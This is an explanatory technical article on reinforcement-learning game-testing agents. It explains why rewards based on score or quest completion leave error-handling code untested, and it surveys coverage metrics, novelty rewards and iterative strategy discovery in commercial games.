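# Reward proxies in game-testing agents: why score and task completion miss structural coverage

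## What does a game-testing agent do, and what is it supposed to cover?

A game-testing agent is a program that plays a video game to find its faults. It sends the game the inputs a player would send, such as button presses or movement commands, while testers or other software watch for crashes and wrong behaviour. Winning matters only because an agent must play well to reach some parts of the game. Many of these agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Whoever sets up the test chooses what earns the reward, usually high-level game feedback such as the score, the level reached or whether a quest is complete. The purpose of the test, however, is to run the game's code, including the code for handling mistakes, and find where it fails.

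### Why studios want automated testers

Games now change constantly after release. Under the "Games as a Service" business model, a studio keeps adding quests and items to hold its players, and every patch can break code that used to work (Mu, Yoda and colleagues, *Synergizing Code Coverage and Gameplay Intent*, 2025). *Regression Testing of Massively Multiplayer Online Role-Playing Games* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses internal reports from the Chinese publisher NetEase to describe one of the publisher's games, *Justice*. The game had 15,147 quests, which took more than 200 hours to complete even with shortcuts. Its developers produced three internal versions and made more than 400 commits (separate changes to the code) a day. Its thirty professional testers could test little beyond the main story, and players often found the remaining bugs after release.

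Even without updates, large games are hard to test. Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues at Electronic Arts (2023) estimate in *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* that testing the 601 features of *Battlefield V* by hand takes around half a million hours, or about 300 work-years. Faults still get through testing. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) cites an earlier study in which 80% of 50 popular games needed urgent updates.

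Studios have long used scripted bots for some of this work. These bots typically follow a navigation mesh, a map of the surfaces characters can walk on, so they rarely reach the odd corners where players get stuck. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021) adds that studios usually have to rewrite the scripts when a game changes, but can retrain a learning agent with little alteration. Automated players are also reaching smaller developers. In September 2026, the game platform Roblox announced a Playtest Agent with multiplayer support for the people who build games on it (Takahashi, 2026, *Roblox shows off Playtest Agent for Roblox devs to test games*).

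### How an agent learns to play

Researchers usually describe play as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the game is in a state s. In a cooking game like *Overcooked*, the state might consist of the chef's position, what the chef is holding and what is in each pot. The agent chooses an action a, such as picking up a tomato. The game then moves to a new state s′, possibly with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward r, which can be zero or negative. The agent's policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s.

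Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a late reward counts. Wu and colleagues and Mu and colleagues both use 0.99, so a reward of 100 for a delivered dish adds about 67 to the return if it arrives at step 40 and about 45 if it arrives at step 80. Discounting alone therefore favours quick delivery, and the small penalty that both teams subtract for every step favours it further.

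The learning rule that Wu and colleagues use, Q-learning, is simple enough to follow by hand. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s, and it corrects the estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, which Wu and colleagues set at 0.1, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the chef happens to make a delivery worth 100, which ends the game. The estimate for that last action rises to 10. The next time the chef takes the step before the delivery, the estimate for that step rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 10, or 0.99. With repetition, the value spreads back along the route until the agent can follow it from the start. During training the agent also takes some actions at random to find new routes, and Wu and colleagues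 set this exploration rate at 0.3.

The formula uses only the states, the action and the reward, so the correction is the same whether or not the action runs a line of code that no earlier test had run.

Most games have far too many states for a table of estimates. Bergdahl and colleagues, Gillberg and colleagues, and Mu and colleagues all use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a neural network to compute the policy. PPO raises the probability of actions that earned more reward than average and limits how much the policy can change in one update.

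### What counts as covered

Structural coverage is the share of a program's parts that a set of test runs has executed. Testers measure it by adding instrumentation, small probes that record which parts run. The result depends on whether they count functions, lines or branches. LLVM's *Source-based Code Coverage*, the manual for a coverage tool that comes with a widely used compiler, defines function coverage as the percentage of functions that have run at least once. Line coverage is the percentage of executable lines inside function bodies that have run. Branch coverage counts how many outcomes of the program's decisions the runs have taken, such as the true and false sides of an "if". In a later edition of the manual, the tool prints separate true and false counts for each condition. Mu and colleagues also count two branches for a changed if-else statement.

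A short function shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose that a cooking game handles deliveries like this:

```
def deliver_dish(dish, order, clock):
    if not dish.plated:
        return reject("needs a plate")
    if dish.recipe != order.recipe:
        return reject("wrong dish")
    if clock.expired():
        return close_order(order)
    score.add(order.points)
    return accept(order)
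```

The `deliver_dish` function checks whether the dish is on a plate, whether the recipe is right and whether time has run out. Each check can be true or false, which makes six branch outcomes. A successful delivery covers three of them (true, true and false), so a player who has just won the game has reached 50% branch coverage of this function. Line coverage is higher, since five of the eight lines in the body have run, and function coverage is already 100%.

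Repeating the success adds nothing. Coverage tools can merge the records of many runs, and after ten thousand perfect deliveries the merged total is still three of six. The rest takes failures:

| Delivery | On a plate? | Recipe right? | Time run out? | Outcomes taken so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and on time | yes | yes | no | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| No plate | no | not reached | not reached | 4 of 6 (67%) |
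| Wrong dish | yes | no | not reached | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Correct but late | yes | yes | yes | 6 of 6 (100%) |

The late delivery is the difficult case for an agent because the chef has to cook the right dish, plate it, and then wait until the clock runs down.

State coverage is the number or share of distinct game situations that the agent has visited. It has no standard unit. *How to Measure Game Testing* (Coppola, Fulcini and colleagues, 2024) collects 26 metrics from the literature on game testing, including the share of a level's area that the tests explored, the share of possible paths through it, and the share of interactable objects that they triggered. Wu and colleagues count unique states after discarding information they consider irrelevant and sorting quantities such as health points into intervals, so the tester's choice of intervals determines whether 57 and 58 health points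 count as the same state.

An agent can cover most of a game's states and still miss much of its code. *CA2* (Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues, 2026), from McGill University and the game company Ubisoft, notes that the same game state can lead to different function calls depending on the action. A chef at the delivery counter with a finished dish can hand it over or drop it on the floor, and each action runs different code. Code coverage percentages also depend on arbitrary choices about which functions to count. In the survival game *Crafter*, Adaikkappan and colleagues tracked 293 gameplay functions, then discarded those that ran at every step whatever the agent did, which left 94 as possible targets.

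Collecting code coverage can also slow a large commercial game enough to break its tests. *Assessing the Feasibility of Selective Instrumentation for Runtime Code Coverage* (Gauk, Romoff and colleagues, 2026) examined games with more than a million functions each. Adding line-level probes throughout one game cut its median frame rate to about 30% of normal. In automated tests that had all passed before, full line-level instrumentation caused 23 of 44 to fail in one game and 6 of 31 in another, because loading timed out or the physics ran too slowly. Lighter probes that record only functions broke no tests, but they still cut the frame rate to about 37% of normal. Gauk and colleagues propose instrumenting only the functions that a commit has changed, which kept frame rates above 90% of normal for typical commits. Score needs no added probes, which may be part of its appeal as a reward. Gauk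 and colleagues also note that earlier machine-learning work on game testing tracked bugs found or gameplay covered and did not measure which source code ran.

### Recognising a fault

Running faulty code does not by itself reveal the fault. A test also needs an oracle, the part that decides whether the program's output was correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return true for leap years. The function returns false for 1900, which was not a leap year, but the oracle can judge that output only if it already has the correct answer. For most real programs nobody has the right answers in advance, which researchers call the oracle problem.

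Coppola and colleagues found that most automated game testing uses implicit oracles, meaning that a test passes unless the game crashes or shows an evident bug. Wu and colleagues, for example, mainly detect crashes and "stuck" bugs, in which the state does not change for a set time. If `deliver_dish` added 10 points where the designers had intended 20, an agent with only those two checks would run the faulty line at every delivery and report nothing. Coverage can show that a test never ran a piece of code, but how well it predicts the bugs a test will find is an empirical question.

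### What an agent observes and what earns it reward

Testers classify their methods by how much of a program's internals they can access. Black-box testers have no access, white-box testers have the source code, and gray-box testers have partial access. Company policy often determines which method testers can use. NetEase, for example, restricts access to source code for confidentiality, so Wu and colleagues describe game testing there as mostly black-box.

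The word "gray-box" has a narrower sense in fuzzing, a technique that runs a program on unexpected or malformed inputs to make it fail. There it usually means that feedback from each run, typically code coverage, guides the choice of the next inputs. AFL++, the example in *Stateful Embedded Fuzzing with Peripheral-Accurate SystemC Virtual Prototypes* (2026), uses coverage to generate inputs that reach new execution paths. Even within fuzzing, the boundaries between black-box, gray-box and white-box are not strict. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, notes that black-box fuzzers may collect some information about their runs and that white-box fuzzers often use approximations.

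A gray-box fuzzer of this sort has coverage built into its search. A game agent with a partial view of the program may not, because access determines only what the agent can observe, while training reinforces whatever the reward measures. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), a platform for training agents on Atari 2600 games, keeps access and reward separate. It can give an agent the screen image, the contents of the console's memory, or both, and the reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next. An agent given the memory may learn to score better, but this reward still trains it only to increase its score.

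The agents at Electronic Arts have the same division. Gillberg and colleagues trained one to fly helicopters in *Battlefield 2042* using values read directly from the game's internals, including velocity, rotation, distance to the ground and the relative positions of the next waypoints. The agent earned reward for staying near the line between waypoints, facing the next one, getting closer to it and reaching it, and was penalized for flying sideways or upside down, but no part of the reward measured which code ran.

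Information about the game's code can be part of the agent's input, its reward, or both. Adaikkappan and colleagues use it for both. Their agent receives the call stack, a list of the functions that its last action triggered, and the reward is 0 when a chosen target function appears in the list and −1 when it does not. In SMART, built by Mu and colleagues, code probes are used to calculate the reward, while the policy takes the game state as input.

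### The claim about the happy path

Mu and colleagues argue against high-level feedback in the related-work section of their December 2025 paper. Most agents that test games by playing them, they write, run in black-box or gray-box environments and act on feedback such as scores or task completion. The fundamental limitation they see is "the agent's tendency to converge on a single optimal strategy", the happy path. In their example, an agent learning a cooking quest finds the most efficient way to deliver the dish. It therefore avoids burning ingredients or combining invalid items, and the error-handling code that came with the update never runs. The agent shows that a player can finish the quest, but it would reach only three of the six outcomes in `deliver_dish`.

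"Gray-box" in that passage must mean partial access in a broad sense, since an agent whose search followed coverage would not be acting on score alone. Elsewhere in the paper, Mu and colleagues list gray-box techniques among the code-centric methods. The label is therefore a poor guide to which agents the claim covers, and an agent's reward is a much better one.

The claim is that the policy narrows to one route and that the code off that route makes up "a significant portion of the structural changes". The first part can be true without the second. If an update contains little error handling, even an agent that had narrowed completely would lose little coverage. Measured coverage also depends on which runs the tester counts, because convergence describes the end of training. A tester who records only the finished policy covers just the happy path, while one who merges coverage from the whole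 of training also includes the random actions of the early games, such as burning onions or delivering a dish without a plate.

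## Why does an agent rewarded for score or task completion leave code untested?

An agent rewarded for score or for finishing a quest leaves code untested for three separate reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others. First, many different runs earn the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to prefer the run that executes more code. Second, training favours the route that earns the most reward, until the agent seldom takes any other. Third, coverage is measured over a whole set of runs, so a branch executed twice counts only once, while ordinary reward is added up run by run.

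### Different runs earn the same reward

In *Overcooked*, Mu and colleagues gave their agents 200 points for finishing a quest, subtracted 0.1 at every step and ended each game after at most 300 steps. A chef who stands still for a whole game gets a discounted return of about −9.5. A chef who spends all 300 steps burning onions and trying to deliver them without a plate gets exactly the same return, though only the second chef has run any error-handling code. Two chefs who each deliver the dish in 45 steps also get the same return, even if one of them first tried to deliver it without a plate and made up the lost step elsewhere.

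Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove a general version of this for language models that learn to solve mathematics problems. An automatic checker gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The quantity that training maximises is then the total probability of a correct answer:

J(π) = sum of π(y) over all correct answers y

A model that always writes the same correct solution reaches the maximum, J = 1. So does a model that spreads its answers evenly over every correct solution, and so does any mixture in between. The objective therefore does not favor any of these models over the others. The same sum describes an agent that receives 1 for finishing a quest and 0 otherwise, with routes through the quest in place of written solutions. Discounting and the step penalty break some of the ties, but routes of equal length still receive the same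 reward.

Choosing different reward values cannot fix this as long as the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a short proof. Any such reward fixes a set of best actions for each state, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always picks from those sets, so the reward can permit variety but cannot require it. If the left and right delivery counters are equally good, a policy that alternates between them is optimal, but so is one that always uses the left one. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

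### Training concentrates on the best-paid route

Usually the run that executes extra code also takes longer, and then it pays less. The settings of Mu and colleagues, with their discount factor of 0.99, allow a worked illustration. Their agents took about 45 steps on average when they earned reward only for the quest, and about 55 when they also earned it for running new code. A game that finishes at step T returns

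G(T) = 200 × 0.99^(T−1) − 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^(T−1))

| | Finish in 45 steps | Finish in 55 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted value of the 200 points | 128.5 | 116.2 |
| Discounted step penalties | −3.6 | −4.2 |
| Return | 124.9 | 112.0 |

The ten-step detour lowers the agent's return by about 12.9. Nearly all of that comes from receiving the 200 points later, and only 0.6 from the step penalty, so removing the penalty would hardly help. Without discounting, the detour would lower the return by only one point. Even one failed attempt to deliver a dish, which takes one extra step, lowers the discounted return by about 1.3.

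Suppose the tester adds a bonus for reaching the code on the detour, and the agent collects it at step 20. Discounting reduces a reward at that step to about 83% of its original value, so the bonus must exceed about 15.6 to make the detour worthwhile. If the tester rewards each piece of code only once, the detour lowers the agent's discounted return by 12.9 again in every later game, and further training steers the agent back to the short route.

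An agent can concentrate on one route even when another earns the same reward. Lochab and colleagues explain how this happens in GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer with the others in its batch. For example, an agent might finish a quest by route A in 30% of its games and by route B in 20%, and fail in the rest. A batch of 100 games then contains about 30 examples of A and 20 of B. Each success reinforces its route by the same amount, so A receives about 50% more reinforcement than B. The next batch contains a larger share of A, and the gap grows. In a small test, Lochab and colleagues started a model with equal probabilities for three correct answers. By chance, one answer was slightly more common in an early batch, and further training concentrated the model on that answer.

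Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the objective itself. Expected return weights the reward of each outcome by how often the agent already produces it, so common outcomes receive larger updates. In a test on a grid with four equally good regions, an agent trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied actions. When they divided each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the batch, the agent spread its probability over all four regions, and its distance from the ideal distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional version of the grid, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

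Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, which probably overstates how fast it happens among routes with exactly equal rewards. How strongly training reinforces a successful route depends on how far its reward is above the average. Once nearly every game succeeds, a success is barely above average, so the reinforcement weakens and the less common route can survive for a long time. A route with a lower reward than the others lacks this protection, because its reward stays below the average.

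Lochab and colleagues prove that a small enough entropy bonus makes an even spread over the correct answers the single best policy, yet Sinha and colleagues gave their agent an entropy bonus and still saw it settle on one region. These findings can both hold, because a bonus can change which policy is best without ensuring that training finds it. Lochab and colleagues also warn that a bonus for general randomness can push a model towards wrong answers. They instead penalised uneven use of correct answers, which increased the variety of equations in correct solutions by up to 45% at similar accuracy.

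These proofs and tests mostly concern a single choice among finished outcomes, while a game agent makes hundreds of small choices in a row. These results give good reason to expect narrowing in games, but only experiments can show how much occurs in a particular game.

### Rare branches, during training and afterwards

A trained agent usually keeps a little randomness, so the code off its favourite route becomes rare and not strictly impossible to reach. How rare makes a great difference. If a branch runs with probability p in each game, the chance that it runs at least once in K independent games is

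1 − (1 − p)^K

For example, if a chef hits a branch in 5% of games early in training, the chance of reaching it at least once in 100 games is 99.4%. If training lowers the rate to 0.05%, that chance falls to 4.9%. To have a 95% chance of reaching the branch, a tester would need 59 games at the early rate and about 6,000 at the later one.

Lochab and colleagues use the same formula to explain why a lost alternative rarely comes back. An answer that never appears in a batch contributes nothing to the update, so the model has no examples to relearn it from. For a game tester, this means that as p falls, the branch drops out of both the test runs and the experience the agent learns from.

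Code that runs only after several unusual actions is the most likely to go untested. In `deliver_dish`, for example, the chef has to wait before making a late delivery. If the chef strays from the usual route with a 5% probability at each step, independently of the previous step, ten idle steps in a row happen about once in ten trillion attempts.

Under the same formula, the chance of covering a branch depends heavily on whether the tester counts games played during training. Suppose that training lasts 1,000 games, and that the chance of hitting a branch is 5% per game in the first 100, when the agent plays badly, and 0.05% per game in the other 900. The chance of covering the branch is 99.6% if the tester counts all the training games, 36% if the tester counts only the last 900, and 4.9% if the tester counts only 100 games played by the finished policy.

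The SMART system of Mu and colleagues keeps one record of covered code throughout training, so a branch that an agent runs once by accident in an early game still counts as covered. This record fairly represents what the whole test exercised, but not what the finished policy will cover when a studio saves it and runs it on the next version of the game. That run leaves out the clumsy early games, so it is likely to miss any fault that the new version introduced into code only those games reached.

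### Coverage belongs to a set of runs

An obvious fix is to reward the agent for the code it executes in each game. In `deliver_dish`, a correct or late delivery takes three of the six branch outcomes, a wrong dish takes two, and a missing plate takes one. An agent that earns a point for each outcome therefore does best by repeating either a correct or a late delivery forever.

The four kinds of delivery add up to nine points, but together they cover only six distinct outcomes, because they overlap. Comparing three ways to spend four deliveries shows what a reward for each run leaves out:

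| Choice of deliveries | Average outcomes per run | Distinct outcomes after four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and on time, every time | 3 | 3 |
| One of the four kinds at random each time | 2.25 | 4.7 on average |
| Each of the four kinds once | 2.25 | 6 |

The repetitive tester has the highest average but the lowest coverage. The random and systematic testers have the same average and differ only in whether they keep track of earlier runs.

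The mathematical name for this kind of overlap is submodularity. Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a function F that gives a value to a set of visited states. Whenever the set A lies inside a larger set B, a new element v must satisfy

F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B)

A new item adds at least as much to a short record as to a longer record that contains the short one. A late delivery adds three outcomes to an empty record, one to a record that already has a correct delivery, and none to a record that already has a late delivery. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a drone that surveys gorilla nests, where flying over a region a second time yields little new information. They point out that a reward that simply adds up a value for each location cannot represent the survey.

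Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning can ignore the difference between one run and many. Its objective is a weighted sum of how often the agent visits each state. The expected value of that sum is the same whether it is averaged over ten runs or infinitely many, so the same policy is best in both cases. This is not true of goals such as visiting all states equally often. In a three-state example with runs of six steps, the best policy for a single run used a record of the states it had visited to cover them evenly every time. A policy optimised for the long-run average chose actions at random and sometimes visited the states unevenly. The maximum loss from optimising for the long-run average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so memory should matter most to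 a tester who can do only a few runs.

Some goals of this kind cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives examples. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position. Another has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. A kitchen version would have a chef visit two counters, hand over a dish at one and drop a dish at the other, so that the code for both actions runs. The chef can do this in two ways, depending on which counter gets the handover. Any Markov reward that makes both plans optimal has to make each action a best action at each counter, so it also makes it optimal to hand over the dish at both.

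Such cases also arise among randomly generated tasks. In nearly every setting that Abel and colleagues tried, using small environments, some of the tasks could not be expressed as a reward, and the share of these tasks rose as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. Their result concerns deterministic policies and rewards without memory, and they did not study code coverage.

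Adding memory removes the obstacle in principle. If the state includes a record of every branch already covered, a reward for new branches becomes an ordinary Markov reward. But the number of possible records doubles with each branch. The *Overcooked* update that Mu and colleagues tested contained around 100 changed branches, which allows about 10³⁰ possible records.

Finding the best plan is also hard. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best achievable value for every submodular problem. This result concerns the worst case, and their method, which rewards the agent at each step only for what that step adds, worked well on problems from exploring buildings to car racing.

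Testers often run many copies of a game at once, so several agents contribute to one record. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies a similar problem with drones that monitor traffic. Observing a road again right away has no value, but the value recovers as the information goes out of date. When each drone remembers only its recent positions, the algorithm's performance guarantee is stronger the faster the value recovers. If the value never recovers, only the first visit to a road counts, and the guarantee drops to zero. Branch coverage has no such recovery, at least until a commit changes the code and the old result no longer counts.

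Other objectives count repeat visits as well as the first. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026) proposes a family of objectives in which each repeat visit adds less value than the one before, with a setting that shifts the emphasis towards whatever the agent has explored least.

Choosing well from existing runs is much easier than producing them. Zolfimoselo and colleagues cite a classical result on picking a fixed number of items to maximize a submodular value. Repeatedly taking the item that adds the most achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. A tester with a large store of recorded games can therefore easily select a good short list, provided the store contains varied games.

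### The hockey experiment

*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) shows both the narrowing and a remedy for it in a commercial game. The team, at Electronic Arts, worked on a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Human testers look for exploits in the computer-controlled goalie, meaning tricks that score far too easily, and they have to repeat the search whenever the goalie's behaviour changes. The team trained agents to do the searching. Bergdahl and colleagues at the same company had earlier used a reward chosen by the tester to make agents exploit a game's mechanics.

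Each agent controlled one forward against one goalie. It had a human player's controls for skating, stick handling and decoy moves, but could act only once every five frames, which ruled out superhuman reactions. The agent received a reward for every goal, and smaller rewards for moving the puck closer to the net and for shots the game rated as likely to score. The learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, encourages varied actions during training. Training stopped when an agent reached a 90% scoring chance or had not improved for 50,000 steps.

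Fuchs and colleagues first trained 20 agents independently, each from a different random starting point. Nine learned to take a snapshot from the left side of the goal, and the other eleven learned to take a backhand shot from the right. A twenty-first agent would probably have learned one of the same two patterns. To find anything else, the developers would have had to fix the goalie and then start over.

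One remedy, Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), trains agents one after another and keeps a list of what they have found. After each agent finishes training, RAID lets it score 100 goals and records its most common type of shot and its average shooting position. The next agent starts from scratch and earns nothing for a shot of the same type taken within two metres of that position. Testers can also start the list with known strategies, such as ways of scoring that the designers intended.

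Ten rounds of RAID found both of the original patterns and eight more. A longer experiment of 30 rounds took 48 hours on a single computer and found 19 strategies that scored at least 10% of the time, only three of them in the last 11 rounds. When the team showed its first results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. Those exploits were still present because the experiment used an outdated version of the game.

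The comparison suggests that the reward caused the narrowing, because little else changed. The RAID agents had the same learning algorithm, controls and information as the first 20. Their training time was not unusual either, averaging around an hour and a half each, while the first 20 had taken between 16 minutes and two and a half hours. The two-metre rule forces the recorded strategies to differ, so their variety alone proves little. But most of the new strategies also scored, which means that agents of this kind had been able to learn them all along. The agents' ability, or the number of weaknesses left in the goalie, seems to have become the limit only in the later rounds.

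RAID also avoids the problem that coverage is a property of a set of runs. It keeps the list of earlier finds outside the agents and holds it fixed while each one trains. Each agent therefore has an ordinary reward, but across the series only new finds earn credit.

The list's usefulness depends on how well it describes each strategy. One agent learned to shoot from two places depending on where it started, so about a third of its shots fell outside the forbidden circle, and later agents could still earn reward for shots like these. Other agents found ways to score without shooting, which the system at first failed to record. Agents in the two RAID experiments, which began from different random seeds, also found partly different strategies. An exploit's failure to reappear after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked, and human testers still have to check it.

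Scoring was a sensible reward here because the team was looking for faults that let a player score. An agent that scores on nine attempts out of ten has found either an exploit or a move the designers intended, and a person can tell which by watching. Fuchs and colleagues decided against a general bonus for exploring new situations because it would have made the agents worse at scoring. They did not measure which code ran, and ten ways to beat the goalie may run much the same functions. Their agents would have received no reward for finding a fault that made scoring harder, or one that crashed the game when the puck left the rink.

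## Does rewarding new game states close the gap?

Rewarding an agent for new game states closes part of the gap. The reward shrinks as a state becomes familiar, so repeating a route yields less reward and the agent has a reason to visit places that have nothing to do with winning. But a game can run the same few functions in thousands of different states, and it can run error-handling code without changing the state. In a cooking game, for example, an agent can explore the entire kitchen and never try to deliver a dish without a plate.

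### Counting visits

The simplest novelty reward keeps a count N(s) of the agent's visits to each state s. Every visit raises the count by one and earns a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. A common formula is

bonus = c / √N(s)

where the constant c sets how much novelty is worth next to any other reward. Take c = 1, and let the state be the chef's position. The first visit to a spot earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Suppose the chef has stood at the delivery counter 400 times and behind the freezer four times. The latest visit to the freezer earned 0.5 and the latest visit to the counter earned 0.05, so training now pushes the agent towards the freezer. After another 96 visits the freezer pays only 0.1, and some other neglected corner pays more.

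The counts carry over from one game to the next, so the agent's reward, unlike score, reflects earlier runs. But the reward for the same move keeps changing, so the agent has to keep relearning where the bonus is.

In a 3D game an agent almost never returns to exactly the same coordinates, so the tester has to decide which positions count as one place. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, kept a list of visited points. A position more than five metres from every point on the list became a new point, and any other position added a visit to the nearest one. Their bonus fell in a straight line:

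bonus = 0.5 × (1 − N/500)

The agents earn almost 0.5 for reaching a new point, half that for the 250th visit, and nothing for the 500th. Under the square-root formula, the bonus halves by the fourth visit. The slower decline probably helps when a place is hard to reach, because the agents can practise reaching it many times before the reward runs out.

### Rewarding prediction errors

Counting visits to each state works badly when the state is a screenshot. Two screenshots of the same corner usually differ in a few pixels, so almost every screenshot is counted as a new state. A curiosity reward instead uses the prediction error of a model that learns as the agent plays. In one version, the model predicts what the game will show after the next action. The first time the chef burns an onion, the prediction is poor and the reward is high. After many burnt onions, the model predicts the smoke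 correctly and the reward disappears.

This version has a well-known weakness called the noisy-TV problem. Suppose a lamp in the kitchen flickers at random and is on half the time. If the model represents "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time that more training cannot reduce. An agent can collect this reward forever by watching the lamp. Games are full of flames, rain and opponents that behave partly at random.

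Liu, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Inspector*, used a variant called random network distillation, which avoids some of the trouble. It works with two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each screenshot into a list of 512 numbers. The numbers mean nothing, but the same screenshot always produces the same list. The second network learns to reproduce these lists from the screenshots that the agent has seen so far. The reward is the squared difference between the two outputs:

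reward = ‖f(s) − f̂(s)‖²

Here f is the fixed network and f̂ is the one that learns. The difference between their outputs is small for familiar screenshots and usually large for unfamiliar ones. Because f̂ doesn't have to predict the next frame, the flickering lamp soon stops earning the agent a reward, as both the lit kitchen and the dark kitchen become familiar. Random static on a screen can still attract the agent, because each frame is new.

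A count of positions ignores the lamp and the static altogether, but it also ignores everything else that happens without the agent moving.

### From winning to exploring

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019) tried to balance winning and exploring in *Wuji*, the first large study of this kind. They began by analysing 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games, and derived four test oracles from them. According to the summary in *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games*, their testing system, also called *Wuji*, looks for crashes, stuck players, poor game balance and logical errors, in which the game reaches an invalid state.

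Zheng and colleagues argued that a tester needs both to make progress in a game and to explore it. Some bugs appear only after the player completes a difficult task, so an agent that cannot make progress will never find them. Exploring raises the chance of finding bugs off the winning route. *Wuji* combines reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search, which maintains a population of policies and scores them on both goals. A policy normally survives unless another does at least as well on both goals and better on at least one, so a policy that seldom wins but explores widely can stay in the population. The team tested *Wuji* on a simple game, *Block Maze*, and two commercial combat games, where it found three previously unknown bugs that the developers confirmed.

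Results from such agents can depend heavily on their settings. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks* (2022) compared the learning part of *Wuji* with other algorithms on *Block Maze*. Changing only the learning rate raised one agent's average state coverage from 52 to 68.4 and the average number of bugs it found from 4 to 6.2.

Bergdahl and colleagues at Electronic Arts first rewarded agents for progress towards goals that the tester had placed on a map. The agents found a wall that players could pass through and all five areas where players could get stuck. They spread widely over the map early in training and visited fewer places later, so much of the coverage came while they still played badly.

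Gordillo and colleagues, from the same group, removed the goals and rewarded only novelty. They built a map 500 metres square and 50 metres high, with climbable walls, elevators and long sequences of jumps, and planted known faults in it. About 320 agents explored it at once and trained a single shared policy. Each game lasted about a minute. New games began at places the agents had already reached, with less visited places chosen more often, so an agent could start at the edge of the known area without repeating the journey there.

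The agents took about 24 hours to reach 90% of an estimated 25,000 points. Agents that moved at random but had the same choice of starting places reached only the easy areas, so the choice of starting places was not enough without learning.

Gordillo and colleagues used the record of everything the agents did during training, rather than the trained policy itself. If the policy had later settled into a narrower range of behavior, they would still have had what the agents found in earlier games.

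Liu and colleagues, at Microsoft and the University of Science and Technology of China, wanted a tester that needed no connection to the game's internals, so their agent saw only screenshots. They tried it on two sample games for the Unreal Engine, a shooter and an action role-playing game. It covered more of each map than a human tester or a random agent, although the role-playing map was small enough for the random agent to do well too. It also found two potential bugs. In one, the player could stand in midair after jumping in a certain corner, and in the other, the player could walk into a rock.

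Liu and colleagues suspected that covering the map would miss bugs that appear when players use objects, so they added a detector for important objects and a second policy trained on 25 recordings of people inspecting health packs. When the agent spotted a health pack, it stopped exploring and walked around the pack. However, the agent found both of the reported bugs while exploring.

### Novelty compared with goals and demonstrations

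*Towards Agent-Based Testing of 3D Games using Reinforcement Learning* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2022) compared a novelty reward with a reward for finishing in *Lab Recruits*, a maze game in which buttons open and close doors. A state consisted of the doors and buttons the agent could see and whether each was open or pressed. Because the view changes with every step, sufficiently similar views counted as the same state. One agent received a reward only for reaching its goal. The other also received a bonus for new states and a penalty for repeating old ones too often.

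After training, each agent played a test session using what it had learned. In a 14-room maze, the agent with the novelty bonus observed 80% of the possible door and button conditions, while the agent without it observed 40%. In a smaller level with eight rooms, they observed 92% and 80%, and in the smallest level both observed everything. The bonus helped less with the connections between buttons and doors, where the agents scored 50% and 37% in the 14-room maze. An agent can see a door both open and shut without pressing every button that controls it.

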